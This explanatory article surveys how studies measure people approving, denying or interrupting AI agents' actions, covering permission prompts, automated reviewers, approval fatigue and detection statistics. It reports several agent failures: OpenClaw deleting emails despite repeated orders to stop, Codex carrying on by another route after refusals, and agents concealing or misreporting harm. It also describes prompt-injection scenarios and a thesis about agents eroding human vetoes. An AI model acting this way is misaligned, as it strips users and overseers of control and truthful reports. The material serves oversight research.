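# How experiments measure whether people approve or override AI agents' actions

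## How people approve, block or interrupt an AI agent, and what gets recorded

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands or sending messages. These actions can spend money, expose private data or destroy files, so most agents give a person some way to step in. A familiar one is the permission prompt, which pauses the agent so the person can allow or deny a single action. An approval is the recorded act of allowing an action, whatever the person's reason. An override is the recorded act of denying, stopping, reversing or replacing an agent's action.

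Researchers count approvals and overrides, and use the counts as evidence that people trust an agent, oversee it properly or agree with what it did. But a person can approve an action with much less than full agreement. Full agreement, or endorsement, is an informed judgement that the action is right, which the person would stand by on reflection.

At a May 2026 meeting on AI safety in Singapore, AI companies, government institutes and academics proposed graduated autonomy for agents. People would make decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, and developers would relax the approval requirements as performance data showed an agent to be reliable. Approval records would probably be part of that data, but they can be hard to interpret, because a long run of approvals might come from an agent that deserves more freedom or from a user who has stopped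 reading the requests.

### From the request to the sent email

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and email the external auditor only the summary totals. An attacker has hidden instructions in a vendor's note among the documents, a trick known as prompt injection. The agent follows them and copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks to send that file to the auditor.

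An AI agent sends an email by making a tool call. The language model only produces text, so to act on the world it has to name a tool, which is an operation another service provides, and fill in details such as the recipient and the attachment. Many agents do this through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard under which the agent's application asks each connected service for a list of its tools and later passes the model's calls to that service. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how a checking program can sit between the application and the service and forward each call, hold it for a person or refuse it, so no email is sent until the program forwards the call.

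The user can make some of these decisions before the agent starts. A standing rule sets a whole class of actions to "allow", "ask" or "never". Yan's version has four classes: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. For sending, "never" would block the auditor's email, "ask" would prompt the user, and "allow" would send it without anyone reviewing it. Yan's checking program classifies tools by what they can do in general, not by the details of a particular call, so a rule about sending applies to report.csv as it would to any other attachment. Users can also confine an agent to certain folders or to a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine.

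An automated reviewer is a model that allows, blocks or escalates actions in place of a person. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has used one by default in new sessions on individual and team plans since August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the user's rules apply first, except for allow-rules broad enough to let any code run. The reviewer then blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer route or asks the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

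If the decision does reach the user, the prompt about report.csv looks harmless, even though the file's source is a problem. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary.

A person can also interrupt the agent. In the invoice example, the time to do this is early, while the agent is still copying rows, because an email sends instantly. Typing "stop" may not be enough. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Unlike a check outside the model, an instruction in the conversation works only if the model follows it.

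A user can also undo some of an agent's actions afterward, for example by restoring a deleted file from a backup or rolling back code with a version-control tool such as Git. But the user can't take back invoice rows that the agent has already sent to an auditor.

People mix these methods. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions on permissions, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents, 52.3% said they check the result at the end, and 50.5% said they set limits in advance. So intervention authority, the power to decide whether an action goes ahead, can pass from a rule to a model to a person within a single task, and data from approval prompts alone would cover only part of that process.

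### The parts of an approval step

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveys 59 academic papers, 21 production agent systems and 26 security plugins. Fifteen of the 21 systems prompted for approval while the agent was running. The survey breaks an approval step into six choices, illustrated here with the auditor's email.

| Choice | What designers vary | For the email |
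|---|---|---|
| What the person approves | One command or call, a batch, a whole plan, a file change, a wider permission | The send call, or the plan "reconcile, summarise, send" |
| How finely | Each command, each tool, each checkpoint, a whole session | Every email, or one yes for all of today's emails |
| What triggers the prompt | Every action, leaving the sandbox, a dangerous pattern, estimated risk, a user's rule, the agent's own low confidence | Any email, or only email to outsiders |
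| Which answers the person can give | Allow or deny, allow and remember, edit, allow with comments | Remove the attachment, then send |
| How the system limits fatigue | Remembered permissions, automatic approval inside a sandbox, risk screening, one approval per plan | No prompt for drafts, a prompt for sending |
| What information the person sees | A bare question, the raw command, an explanation of the risk, a preview of changes, a plan | The file name alone, or the file's history |

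The meaning of a recorded approval depends on when the user gave it and what it covered. A user who approved only the agent's plan to send an email never saw the attachment, so the record doesn't show that they approved it. If a user clicks "always allow", the log contains that one decision, and the agent can then send any number of emails without the user deciding on each one.

The information shown in a prompt probably matters most when interpreting a click as a judgement. Hossain and colleagues built four prompts for their scenarios. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added the exact details of the tool call. The third added the user's original restriction and a full log of events in time order. The fourth reorganised the same facts and stated their combined effect, in this case that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. Only the last two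 gave the reader enough information to notice what was wrong. Wang and colleagues found that most prompts in real products give little information, showing a raw command on a single line, and that previews and plans accompany the rarer kinds of approval.

Their count dates from April 2026, before automated review became the default in Claude Code, and the share of actions that reach a person has presumably fallen since. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automated reviewers that offered little transparency or control. In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT required approval for every action covered by a permission policy, and the testers found no way to grant it in advance. In its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, they could not set permissions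 for the browser. The same person doing the same task would therefore record many approvals in one mode and hardly any in the other, even if their attitude stayed the same.

### What a study can log, and what the log omits

Doubts about what a click means predate AI agents. From the 1990s on, researchers described automation complacency, in which people stop checking a machine that usually works. By the early 2010s, studies had found that few users attended to or understood the permission screens they accepted when installing apps, as Hossain and colleagues recount. Salerno and colleagues cite later evidence that people attend less to security warnings when they are repeated.

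With agents, a study can log at least seven things.

- Allow. The record omits the reason. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 20.6% said they approve requests by default and 33.6% said they skim them, and interviewees described clicking through because of a deadline. The record may not even match what happened next. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 security advisories, since fixed, for three agent products. In 12 of them the approval did not cover the effect that the software then carried out.
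- Deny. This can mean "not this action" or "not this whole approach". One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which after a while stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether the new route respected the refusals, and a log of the denials would not settle it.
- Edit. A user who strips the attachment and sends the email has left an unusually informative record. It still doesn't reveal whether they would have let the original go if the prompt had offered only yes and no, which is all that many products offer.
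- Interrupt. People stop agents out of alarm, and also because they have thought of something to add. The absence of an interruption is harder to read: 40.2% of the practitioners said they let agents run with little active monitoring, so a quiet session may have had no observer.
- Undo. It appears only where the action is reversible and the person noticed the effect. Someone who restores a file from their own backup may leave no trace in the agent's log.
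- Decision time. The median decision in the study by Hossain and colleagues took 16.3 seconds with the barest prompt and 38.6 seconds with the full log. Much of that gap is simply reading. A slow answer can come from care or confusion, and the clock doesn't separate them.
- Later regret. No click captures it, so researchers have to ask.

In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five everyday tasks, one of which was drafting and sending an email to a professor. After each task, they rated their experience on five-point scales, including how much they wanted the agent to ask first, and wrote down what had seemed most confusing or risky. OpenClaw sent the email without a preview, and all 20 students complained about this. Their ratings for wanting the agent to ask first averaged 4.65 on the email task and 2.85 or less on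 the others. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought a person should have reviewed it first.

A log of that session would contain a request, a sent email and no override, which could be mistaken for evidence of satisfaction. The ratings also have weaknesses. The researchers call the pattern "delegation regret" and argue that it concerns authorisation, not quality. But the email task also had the lowest rating for success (3.70, against 4.30 or more for the other tasks), so some of the unhappiness may have been about the email itself. Nobody in the study saw a version that asked before sending, so the ratings can't show whether the students would have read the preview.

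Usage logs from deployed products also record users' settings. Anthropic, for instance, tracks how often users reject the agent's plans, how many have written standing allow-rules, and how many sessions start with permission checks switched off. Allow-rules and disabled checks affect how to interpret the logs because both remove prompts that would otherwise have produced a record.

Researchers also need a standard from outside the log to judge whether any of these responses is correct. Yan distinguishes two. The first is whether the assigned task required the action. An action that went beyond the task is overreach, even if the user would welcome it. The second is the participant's own preference, since someone may want the agent to ask before it pays even for a taxi they requested. Approving overreach because it seems handy is therefore an error by the task standard, though it may match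 the user's preference.

### How the studies are built

Most experiments compare one prompt with another, or a prompt with a rule. In a between-subjects study, each person sees only one version. Hossain and colleagues assigned 20 people to each of their four prompts, and each person made 12 decisions. The 960 decisions came from only 80 people, and one careless participant can contribute 12 related mistakes, so the analysis has to account for which decisions came from the same person. In a within-subject study, each person goes through every condition, as the 20 students did with their five tasks. Comparing each student's answers across conditions gives more information from a small sample, but an early surprise can affect later answers. The tasks in that study also differed in several ways. The email was both irreversible and visible to an outsider, and the researchers acknowledge that they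 cannot say which of the two mattered.

Random assignment means that chance decides who gets which version, so any other differences between the groups, such as in caution or experience, are due to luck. Yan first assigned participants at random to per-action approval, an automated reviewer or standing rules, but then recruited extra people for the standing-rules group alone, to bring it closer to the others in size. These later recruits might differ from the earlier participants. A large difference is unlikely because all the recruiting took place on one platform within two days, and Yan reports the randomised sample separately as a check.

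Researchers also choose between a simulated agent and a real one. Yan's participants supervised a scripted day of 18 actions, 7 of them overreach, with no real accounts involved. Everyone faced the same actions, which makes the groups easy to compare, but nobody could lose money. The students had a working agent that sent real email, though from a test account and with invented documents. A working agent can act unexpectedly, as it would in real use, and it may also behave differently from one session to the next.

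A measured difference can be partly due to chance. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of a study. Yan estimated that participants spent 12.9 seconds less in total with standing rules than when approving every action, with an interval from 46.3 seconds less to 20.6 seconds more. The range includes zero, so the data don't establish that rules save time over a day of that length.

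Hossain and colleagues found that participants approved 24.2% of unsafe requests with the reorganised prompt and 32.5% with the chronological log. After adjustment, the reorganised prompt did better by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. If the statistical model and its starting assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies in that interval. The reorganised prompt may well help, but eighty participants were too few to tell, and the result doesn't prove that the layout makes no difference.

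## When an approval counts as endorsement

A researcher who treats a click on "allow" as a judgement that the action was right assumes that the person saw the action that ran, understood what it would do, could have refused without unacceptable consequences, was paying attention, and would stand by the choice later. The log entry would be the same if any of these assumptions were false.

### From a click to a judgement

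A person who approves a prompt may not have seen the action that ran, because the prompt's text can differ from the command behind it. In a study with paid testers, Anthropic deliberately displayed a dangerous command in one prompt but ran nothing dangerous when testers approved it. Their clicks are good evidence of how they treated the text, but not of what the software did. An attacker would do the reverse and put harmless text in front of a harmful command. To prevent this, the system that Hossain and colleagues built ties each approval to the exact details the user reviewed, and checks again if those details change.

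Someone can also see the real command without knowing what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, gives the example of an agent asking to run "cargo build", an ordinary command for compiling a program. If the program depends on a malicious package, the build can read the user's SSH key, a credential for logging in to other machines, and change their command-line settings. The prompt shows only the build command, so even an attentive expert would probably allow it. Better prompts help up to a point. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, participants scored 57.1% on comprehension with the barest prompt and 81.7% with the reorganised one. But when the violation depended on a chain of steps, people with the reorganised prompt still approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests, the same number as people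 with the chronological log.

When refusing would stop someone's work, their approval may mean only that they needed to finish it. Some products run commands inside a sandbox, which may block legitimate builds and tests. The product then offers to run the failed command again outside the sandbox, and a user who refuses can't test their code. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers of this kind push people to switch the sandbox off altogether.

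People can stop paying attention to approval prompts, as they do with app permissions and repeated security warnings. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) adds the example of cookie banners, which people got used to clicking through instead of giving informed consent. An approval leaves the same record whether the developer checked every detail or clicked through the fortieth prompt of the day while on the phone.

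Whether the person would stand by the choice is the hardest condition to observe, because the evidence comes later. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* describes an agent that shares the user's address with a restaurant while trying to make a reservation. The attempt fails, and the agent tries another restaurant, which the user might have preferred all along, but the first one already has the address. A user who had approved sharing it could reasonably wish they hadn't. But people can also regret how something turned out and still think the decision was sensible, so a researcher should ask whether they would make the same choice again, as well as whether they are happy with the result.

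### Overrides and silence

People stop agents for many reasons, so an override is not always a reliable sign of disapproval, even though it takes some effort. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by apparent motive. In the largest group, 32%, people supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, people had enough help to continue alone; in 7%, they wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or deploying; and in 5%, they had changed their requirements.

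At least 19% of the interruptions therefore had no obvious connection to a bad action. Even the largest group mixes corrections of the agent's mistakes with information the agent didn't have. The percentages are approximate because Claude sorted the interruptions and privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from reading the underlying sessions. Motives such as curiosity and habit would be even harder to detect from a transcript. A user who doesn't disapprove of an action might still deny it to see what the agent tries next, or stop the agent before every deployment because they have always deployed by hand.

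Non-intervention is weaker evidence than either kind of click, because even a user who is watching may not be able to tell that something is wrong. Among the harmful cases where Zhong and colleagues could establish what the user knew, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% stayed unaware. Security researchers reported the cases in which users stayed unaware, and the true share is probably higher because people seldom publicly report damage they haven't discovered. The agents often didn't help users notice the harm. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, it carried on as though nothing had happened, and in 11% it gave a false account of events.

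### Being able to intervene and choosing to

People may not override an agent because they don't want to or because they can't. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) calls these two factors propensity and capacity. Capacity is whether a switch exists and someone can throw it. Propensity is how likely the people who hold the switch are to use it. Clark describes effective veto power as the product of the two, though only as shorthand, since there is no agreed scale for capacity. If either factor is close to zero, there will be almost no overrides.

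Clark's subject is more speculative. Clark argues that a very capable agent that had a fixed goal and saw no value in being corrected would have a reason to make human overrides less likely. The distinction between capacity and propensity doesn't depend on that argument and fits present-day agents well.

Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, is the safety researcher in Yan's example of an agent that ignored instructions to stop. When this happened in February 2026, she had a strong propensity to intervene but very little capacity to do so. The Fortune article *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Yue had tried OpenClaw on a test inbox for weeks before connecting it to her real one. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she told it to. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced,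 she explained that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier part of a long session to save space. Her instruction was lost during compaction, and the agent began deleting emails.

In the screenshots Willison describes, Yue asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing, told it at 6:01 not to do that, and ordered it to stop at 6:02 and again, in capitals, at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was on and ended the processes there. Goldman wrote that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails.

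Counting approval and denial clicks would miss most of this. The agent never asked for approval, so she had nothing to deny, and she typed her orders to stop as ordinary messages in the conversation. An analyst who counted only formal overrides might find one event, the end of a process, which could as easily have been a crash or a user shutting down for the evening.

According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, commenters later told Yue that OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a message containing only the word "stop". If so, a remote switch existed and she didn't know how to use it. For Clark, capacity depends only on whether the override is executable, while what people know affects propensity. This seems the wrong way to classify Yue, who was trying as hard as she could. The broader standard in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) works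 better here. It requires that the person overseeing a system have the opportunity, capabilities and resources to stop it, and know which interventions are available.

A low propensity to intervene can reflect either what Clark calls trust or what Clark calls capture, and both produce the same record of few interventions. Under trust, people intervene less because the agent keeps doing good work, and they retain full power to stop it and an accurate view of what it does. Under capture, they intervene less because the agent has distorted their information, narrowed their options or made it harder for them to coordinate. They still formally hold a veto, but it is no longer effective.

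Clark tells them apart by imagining that the overseers' view of the agent is guaranteed to be accurate and asking whether the agent would lose anything. An agent that relies on earned trust would lose nothing. In an experiment, a researcher could give a random half of users a complete and accurate account of what the agent had done, then compare how often the two halves intervene. If the informed half intervened much more, the earlier lack of intervention would have depended on users not knowing what the agent had done.

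With permission prompts, the most common case is probably a user worn down by repetition. This is neither capture nor trust, since nobody has manipulated the user and the user hasn't learned that the agent is reliable. Yue, by contrast, did trust her agent. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* recounts that it had been gaining her trust during weeks on a test inbox. She had good grounds for that trust, but her evidence came from an inbox too small to trigger compaction.

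### The arithmetic of approval rates

Many discussions of oversight start from the overall approval rate, which is the easiest figure to collect. If p is the share of requests that are unsafe, then:

approval rate = (1 − p) × approval of safe actions + p × approval of unsafe actions

Suppose that one request in 1,000 is unsafe and that two reviewers each approve 97% of the safe ones, close to the overall approval rate Anthropic reports for Claude Code. One reviewer blocks every unsafe action and approves 96.90% of all requests. The other blocks only 13.6% of unsafe actions, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught, and approves 96.99% of all requests.

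The two reviewers' approval rates differ by about nine clicks in 10,000. Each reviewer would have to answer roughly 310,000 prompts before a gap of that size reached two standard errors, a common rough threshold for ruling out chance. Even then the gap would be hard to interpret, because a flawless reviewer who approved 97.09% of safe actions would also have an overall approval rate of 96.99%. The one-in-1,000 figure is only an assumption, but at one in 100 the gap would still be less than a percentage point.

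When unsafe requests are rare, the overall approval rate almost entirely measures how people treat safe ones. Results from Hossain and colleagues show how misleading this could be. Participants approved 91.7% of safe requests and 55.0% of unsafe ones with the barest prompt, and 85.8% and 24.2% with the reorganised prompt. If one request in 1,000 were unsafe, switching to the reorganised prompt would lower the overall approval rate by about 5.9 points. Only about 0.03 points of that fall would come from people rejecting more unsafe requests, and the rest would come from people rejecting more safe ones.

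Dividing the approval rate for safe actions by the rate for unsafe ones gives the factor by which an approval should raise the odds that an action is safe. For the reviewer who approves 86.4% of unsafe actions, the factor is 1.12, so that person's approval is very weak evidence that the action is safe. The factor is 1.7 for the barest prompt in the experiment and 3.6 for the reorganised one.

### Separating judgement from a tendency to say yes

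A reviewer can approve fewer unsafe actions by getting better at recognising them or by refusing more actions of every kind. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, distinguishes between the two. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues for applying it to AI-assisted decisions because two groups can perform equally well overall while using different thresholds and making different kinds of mistake.

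In the theory, each request gives the reviewer an impression of how safe it looks. Safe requests tend to look safer than unsafe ones, but the two sets of impressions overlap, and the reviewer approves whatever falls above some threshold. In the basic version, both sets follow bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the centres of the curves, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) measures in standard deviations. For approvals, the formula is:

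d' = z(legitimate approval rate) − z(unsafe approval rate)

The legitimate approval rate is the share of safe, wanted actions that people approve, and the unsafe approval rate is the share of unsafe actions they approve. The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1 and about 97.7% becomes 2. Someone who approves 97% of safe actions and 97% of unsafe ones has a d' of zero, so their approvals contain no information about safety.

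The separate tendency to say yes is called the criterion:

c = −½ × [z(legitimate approval rate) + z(unsafe approval rate)]

A negative c means that the person leans towards accepting requests regardless of their quality, and a positive c means that they lean towards refusing. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses the same convention for people deciding whether to take an AI system's advice. The sign flips if a study counts catching an error as the "yes" response, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) does, so readers have to check which convention a study uses.

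Applying both formulas to the combined decisions for each of the four prompts tested by Hossain and colleagues gives these values:

| Prompt | Safe requests approved | Unsafe requests approved | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 91.7% | 55.0% | 1.26 | −0.75 |
| Exact details of the call | 90.0% | 43.3% | 1.45 | −0.56 |
| Chronological log | 87.5% | 32.5% | 1.60 | −0.35 |
| Reorganised facts | 85.8% | 24.2% | 1.77 | −0.19 |

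People given more information were better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, and they were also less inclined to approve requests in general. This reluctance accounted for much of the drop in unsafe approvals. If participants with the barest prompt had been no better at telling requests apart but had adopted the stricter approval threshold of those with the reorganised prompt, their unsafe approvals would have dropped from 55% to about 33%. Their approvals of safe requests would also have dropped, to about 79%, but the reorganised prompt avoided most of that decline.

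A strong lean towards yes can be reasonable. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for the best threshold, which depends on how rare errors are and how good or bad each outcome is. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the stakes are equal on both sides, a reviewer should block an action only if what they see is 999 times likelier to come from an unsafe action than from a safe one. If handling a dangerous action correctly matters 1,000 times as much as handling a safe one correctly, the reviewer should block once what they see is about equally likely to come from either. Half the requests in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues were unsafe, so participants had far more reason to be suspicious than ordinary users do, and their values of c probably don't apply to everyday use.

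In small studies, a reviewer may block every dangerous action, which gives an unsafe approval rate of zero and an infinite z. The usual correction adds half a case to the count of approvals and one to the total. For the flawless reviewer in the earlier example, d' is then about 3.6 if the study contained 10 dangerous actions and about 4.5 if it contained 100, even though the reviewer behaves the same way in both. The value of d' also depends on how the researchers labelled the actions, so a high value shows that a person sorts actions much as the researchers do, but doesn't show that they would endorse the ones they approve.

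### Endorsing the arrangement instead of the action

People who approve actions without reading them may have decided that checking every one is a poor use of their time. If each prompt takes 10 seconds to read and one request in 1,000 is dangerous, reading everything takes about 2.8 hours per dangerous request. For someone who values an hour at $60, that is about $167 of time to catch each one, assuming they recognise it. A person could know this, decide to let the agent run, and defend that decision afterwards. They would be endorsing a general way of working with the agent without having judged any particular action.

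Some usage data fit this account. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while the most experienced did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. People who had given up on oversight would presumably interrupt less. But an agent that runs without asking for approval also gives its user more occasions to interrupt, and people who disliked working this way may have stopped using Claude Code before they became experienced.

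The reply shows that failing to read isn't proof of negligence, and that a person can reasonably accept a small risk without examining each case. But it doesn't show that their clicks are judgements about individual actions. If the agent deletes a folder under such an arrangement, the user has accepted the risk of a deletion but hasn't agreed that this folder should be deleted.

It also doesn't show that the people clicking through have made such a choice. An arrangement has to meet much the same conditions as an action to count as endorsed. Its user needs a rough idea of how often dangers come up and how bad they are, and few people know either. The $167 looks like good value if the typical danger is losing an afternoon, but terrible value if it is losing an archive. Zhong and colleagues found that 40% of the harmful cases with a known outcome involved data or secrets that nobody could fully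 recover. Public reports probably over-represent disasters, but the possibility of such a loss matters to anyone deciding what not to read.

Whether an approval counts as endorsement also depends on the user's other options. A user who can choose only between constant prompts and none may approve actions without checking them, but would stop if a better option were available. Zhong and colleagues built one such option, a file system that holds an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, it needed fewer user interactions than the existing method and had the same 99% success rate.

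Designers can also mistake a user's habit of approving actions for endorsement of a rule that allows them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests two ways to set approval thresholds: let the user configure them, or learn them from behaviour, so that a user who always approves web searches no longer has to. Learning from behaviour is probably fine for web searches, but for riskier actions it would turn a tired user's clicks into a standing permission they never decided to give. A user who sets the rule directly has at least decided on it. Researchers could also show people a list of the actions their rule had allowed, including harmful ones, and let them change the rule freely. Those who kept it would have endorsed it in a fairly strong sense.

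A person who approves an agent's action can endorse it only on their own behalf. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* points out that consent isn't always individual. An accountant may be happy to let an agent email files without review, but the clients whose invoices are in those files have not agreed to this.

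## Experiments that plant unsafe actions among routine ones

Everyday approval logs rarely record which approved actions were dangerous, so researchers can't use them to measure how often people approve dangerous actions. Researchers can measure this by planting an unsafe action among routine ones. Because they know in advance that the planted action should be blocked, they can count how many people block it.

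The method is older than AI agents. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies that pay people to label data mix in items whose correct label they already know. DiagnosUs, a platform where people classify medical images, uses these items to give workers feedback and determine their rewards.

Researchers also need to record how often people approve safe actions, because d' (how well someone tells safe actions from unsafe ones) and c (how far they lean towards approving or rejecting) are both calculated from the approval rates for safe and unsafe actions.

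### One dangerous command in a coding session

For a study published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced by a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Anthropic also checked how its automated reviewer handled the same commands.

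| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic reports the total that each side blocked and the counts in the two cells where they disagreed (800 and 6). The remaining cells can be calculated by subtraction.

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the reviewer caught 89%. With this many testers, the sampling error in the human figure is only about two percentage points either way. The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a second check. They caught six of the 116 commands that the reviewer let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. People might look much harder at each command if they saw only the few that a reviewer found doubtful, but this study didn't test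 that.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers blocked safe commands, so nobody can calculate their d' from the published figures. If they approved 97% of safe commands, the rate at which Claude Code users approve prompts overall, their d' was about 0.8 and their c about −1.5. If they approved 90%, d' was only about 0.2, and if they approved 99%, it was about 1.2. Across that range, c stays between about −1.2 and −1.7. We can therefore be fairly confident that the testers leaned heavily towards approving commands, but much less confident about how well they could recognise dangerous ones.

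The same gap affects the reviewer's score, since a reviewer that blocked a lot of legitimate work could also reach 89%. Anthropic says about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a block by the reviewer. That suggests the reviewer doesn't block constantly, but the figure doesn't separate correct blocks from mistaken ones.

### Approval fatigue within a session

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) uses the term "approval fatigue" for people clicking "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. The tester study seems to show this effect. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat.

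Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. If sessions had a time limit, people who clicked quickly would have been more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt. The late group would then have had a larger share of careless testers, even if nobody's attention had changed. Anthropic doesn't report how it chose when the command appeared or how many testers were in each group.

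A real decline within each person could also come from learning. Someone who started with no idea how common dangerous prompts were, and then saw 50 safe ones, could reasonably estimate about a 2% chance that the next would be dangerous. They would then need stronger evidence to block a prompt, even if they still read every word.

Responses to safe commands could help distinguish these explanations. Suppose that testers blocked 3% of safe commands early on. If they only became readier to approve, then as the share of dangerous commands they blocked fell from 17% to 5%, the share of safe ones should have fallen from 3% to about 0.5%. If they kept blocking 3% of safe commands, their d' would have fallen from about 0.9 to about 0.2, which would look much more like lost attention. Anthropic presumably has the records needed to check.

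### How far the tester study can be trusted

The testers had no stake in the code and wanted to finish the session, whereas a developer who approves a destructive command at work can lose a week of work or expose a customer's data. The testers may also have assumed that a research vendor wouldn't let them do real damage, and in fact approving the planted prompt never ran anything dangerous. For a tester who believed this, approving the command was a reasonable way to get on with the task, so it is weak evidence of what they would do on their own machine.

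Hiding the purpose of the study doesn't answer this objection. It keeps people from watching for danger just because they know the researchers are counting it, but they can still assume that the environment is safe. Anthropic's better reply uses data from real use. In flagged sessions, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested was more than twice as common under manual approval as under automated review. These users had something to lose, although they chose for themselves between manual approval and automated review.

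The objection also applies more to the 13.6% figure than to the decline. If participants' belief that the study was safe had been equally strong throughout the session, they would have blocked fewer actions from start to finish. The belief could explain the decline only if it grew stronger during the session. That is possible, but it would be a kind of complacency that also occurs in real work.

Anthropic also sells the product that contains the reviewer, and it published the results in the announcement that made the reviewer the default. Its idea of a "clearly dangerous" command probably resembles the one it built into the reviewer, which would favour the reviewer in the comparison. Anthropic reports a test by Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, which attacked the reviewer with synthetic examples. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer in response, and the reviewer's miss rate fell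 from 12% to 7%, including on attacks that Anthropic never saw. This supports the claim that the reviewer catches a lot, but Apollo didn't measure how people would have done on the same attacks.

In a response to the announcement, Willison accepted that constantly asking people to approve actions is unsafe, but pointed to the 11% of dangerous commands that the reviewer missed. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems personally. This advice can still make sense despite the 13.6% catch rate, because a developer examining one important change is in a very different position from a tester answering a long run of routine prompts.

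University researchers have also found low detection rates among people who weren't warned. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 participants realistic tasks with an agent the researchers had compromised. In one task, a note hidden in a résumé manipulated the agent helping to choose a job candidate. The researchers avoided presenting the tasks as a security test, and only 8.6% of participants noticed the deception. This result makes Anthropic's low figure more believable but doesn't confirm its size, because the attacks were designed to be subtle and the study measured whether people noticed a deception, not whether they refused a prompt.

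### A game in which a third of the commands are threats

Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, reports that people performed much better in a browser game where they approved or denied commands from an imaginary coding agent. A round lasts 60 seconds, according to Scale X's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, which introduced the game. Players lose points for approving threats and blocking safe commands, and the game freezes for a few seconds after a mistake.

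The data cover more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, or about 10 per run. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew the game was testing whether they could spot them. On average, they missed about a third of the threats. Players caught every threat in 35.2% of cases, but they did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands in only 20.8%. They approved every command in another 7%.

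| Type of threat | Example | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | Deleting every file on the machine | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system | Adding a hidden scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running untrusted code | Installing a package with a deceptively similar name | 33.4% |
| Reaching outside the project | Reading stored cloud credentials | 35.0% |

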